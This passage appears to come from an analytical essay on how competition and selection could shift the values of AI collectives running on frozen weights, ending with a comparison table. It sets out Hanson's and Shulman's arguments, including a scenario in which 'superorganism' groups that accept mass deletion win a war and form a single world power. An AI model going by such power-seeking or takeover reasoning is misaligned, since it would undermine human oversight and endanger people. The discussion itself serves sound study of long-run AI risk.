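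Selection among groups requires differences that groups can pass on and that affect their success. If every group runs on the same weights, those differences can't come from the weights, but they can come from instructions, records, tools and ways of dividing work. A group that gains resources can run more copies with the same instructions and records, which other groups can also adopt. Selection favors whatever brings in the most computing power, energy and protection, whether or not the agents would have chosen it as an aim. If the collective uses several models, selection could also change how many copies run on each.

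Human values face selection too, but the pressure could be much stronger among digital minds. Hanson expects these minds to multiply faster than their economy can grow, unless regulation stops them, so their wages would quickly fall to what they need to keep running. Groups that did slightly worse would then fail, as poor societies did several centuries ago. Hanson welcomes this stronger selection because he thinks weak selection has let human culture drift in harmful directions. Someone who cares about the agents' original values has less reason to welcome it, since selection favours whichever values help groups survive.

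Strong selection would move the long-run distribution towards competitive values and make the weights' own leanings matter less. It might also favour stability. Shulman argues that the most successful groups of emulations would be "superorganisms", whose members share aims and will accept deletion to further them. Such a group can copy a worker at its best moment for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. It can also trust its members not to work against one another. His talk from the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

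Shulman's starkest example is a war in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. For self-concerned individuals this would be a disaster. A superorganism could treat the deaths as no worse than its daily deletions and replace the dead afterwards. Groups like this might conquer or outbid everyone else and then form a single world power. Selection between groups would then end, and the winner could use its saved copies to preserve its aims.

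Hanson replies that groups can get most of these benefits from property rights, contracts and trade, without sharing values. For example, an emulation could agree before it is created that its life will end when it can no longer pay for itself. He expects shared values to produce organisations somewhat larger than today's, but sees no particular reason for them to grow to cover the world.

If Shulman is right, competition would first change which aims are common and later help keep the winning aims in place. Those aims might be quite different from the ones most agents had when the weights were frozen. Competing groups would also be tempted to train better models, but doing so would end the freeze, and this comparison would no longer apply.

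The table compares an AI collective on frozen weights with a human society.

| Difference | Sense of bound affected | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Reachable range | Slightly narrower |
| | Long-run distribution | Tighter around the shared bias |
| | Rate of drift | Slower by chance, faster when one cause affects every copy |
| Exact records | Rate of drift | Slower |
| | Long-run distribution | Closer to whatever the permanent records favour |
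| No childhood or death | Rate of drift | Slower, by an uncertain amount |
| No hunger or kinship | Reachable range | Wider |
| More exchanges per year | Rate of drift | Faster per year |
| Resets and saved copies | Rate of drift | Slower |
| | Long-run distribution | Tighter around the starting aims, while the group keeps using them |
| Stronger selection between groups | Long-run distribution | Closer to whatever wins resources |
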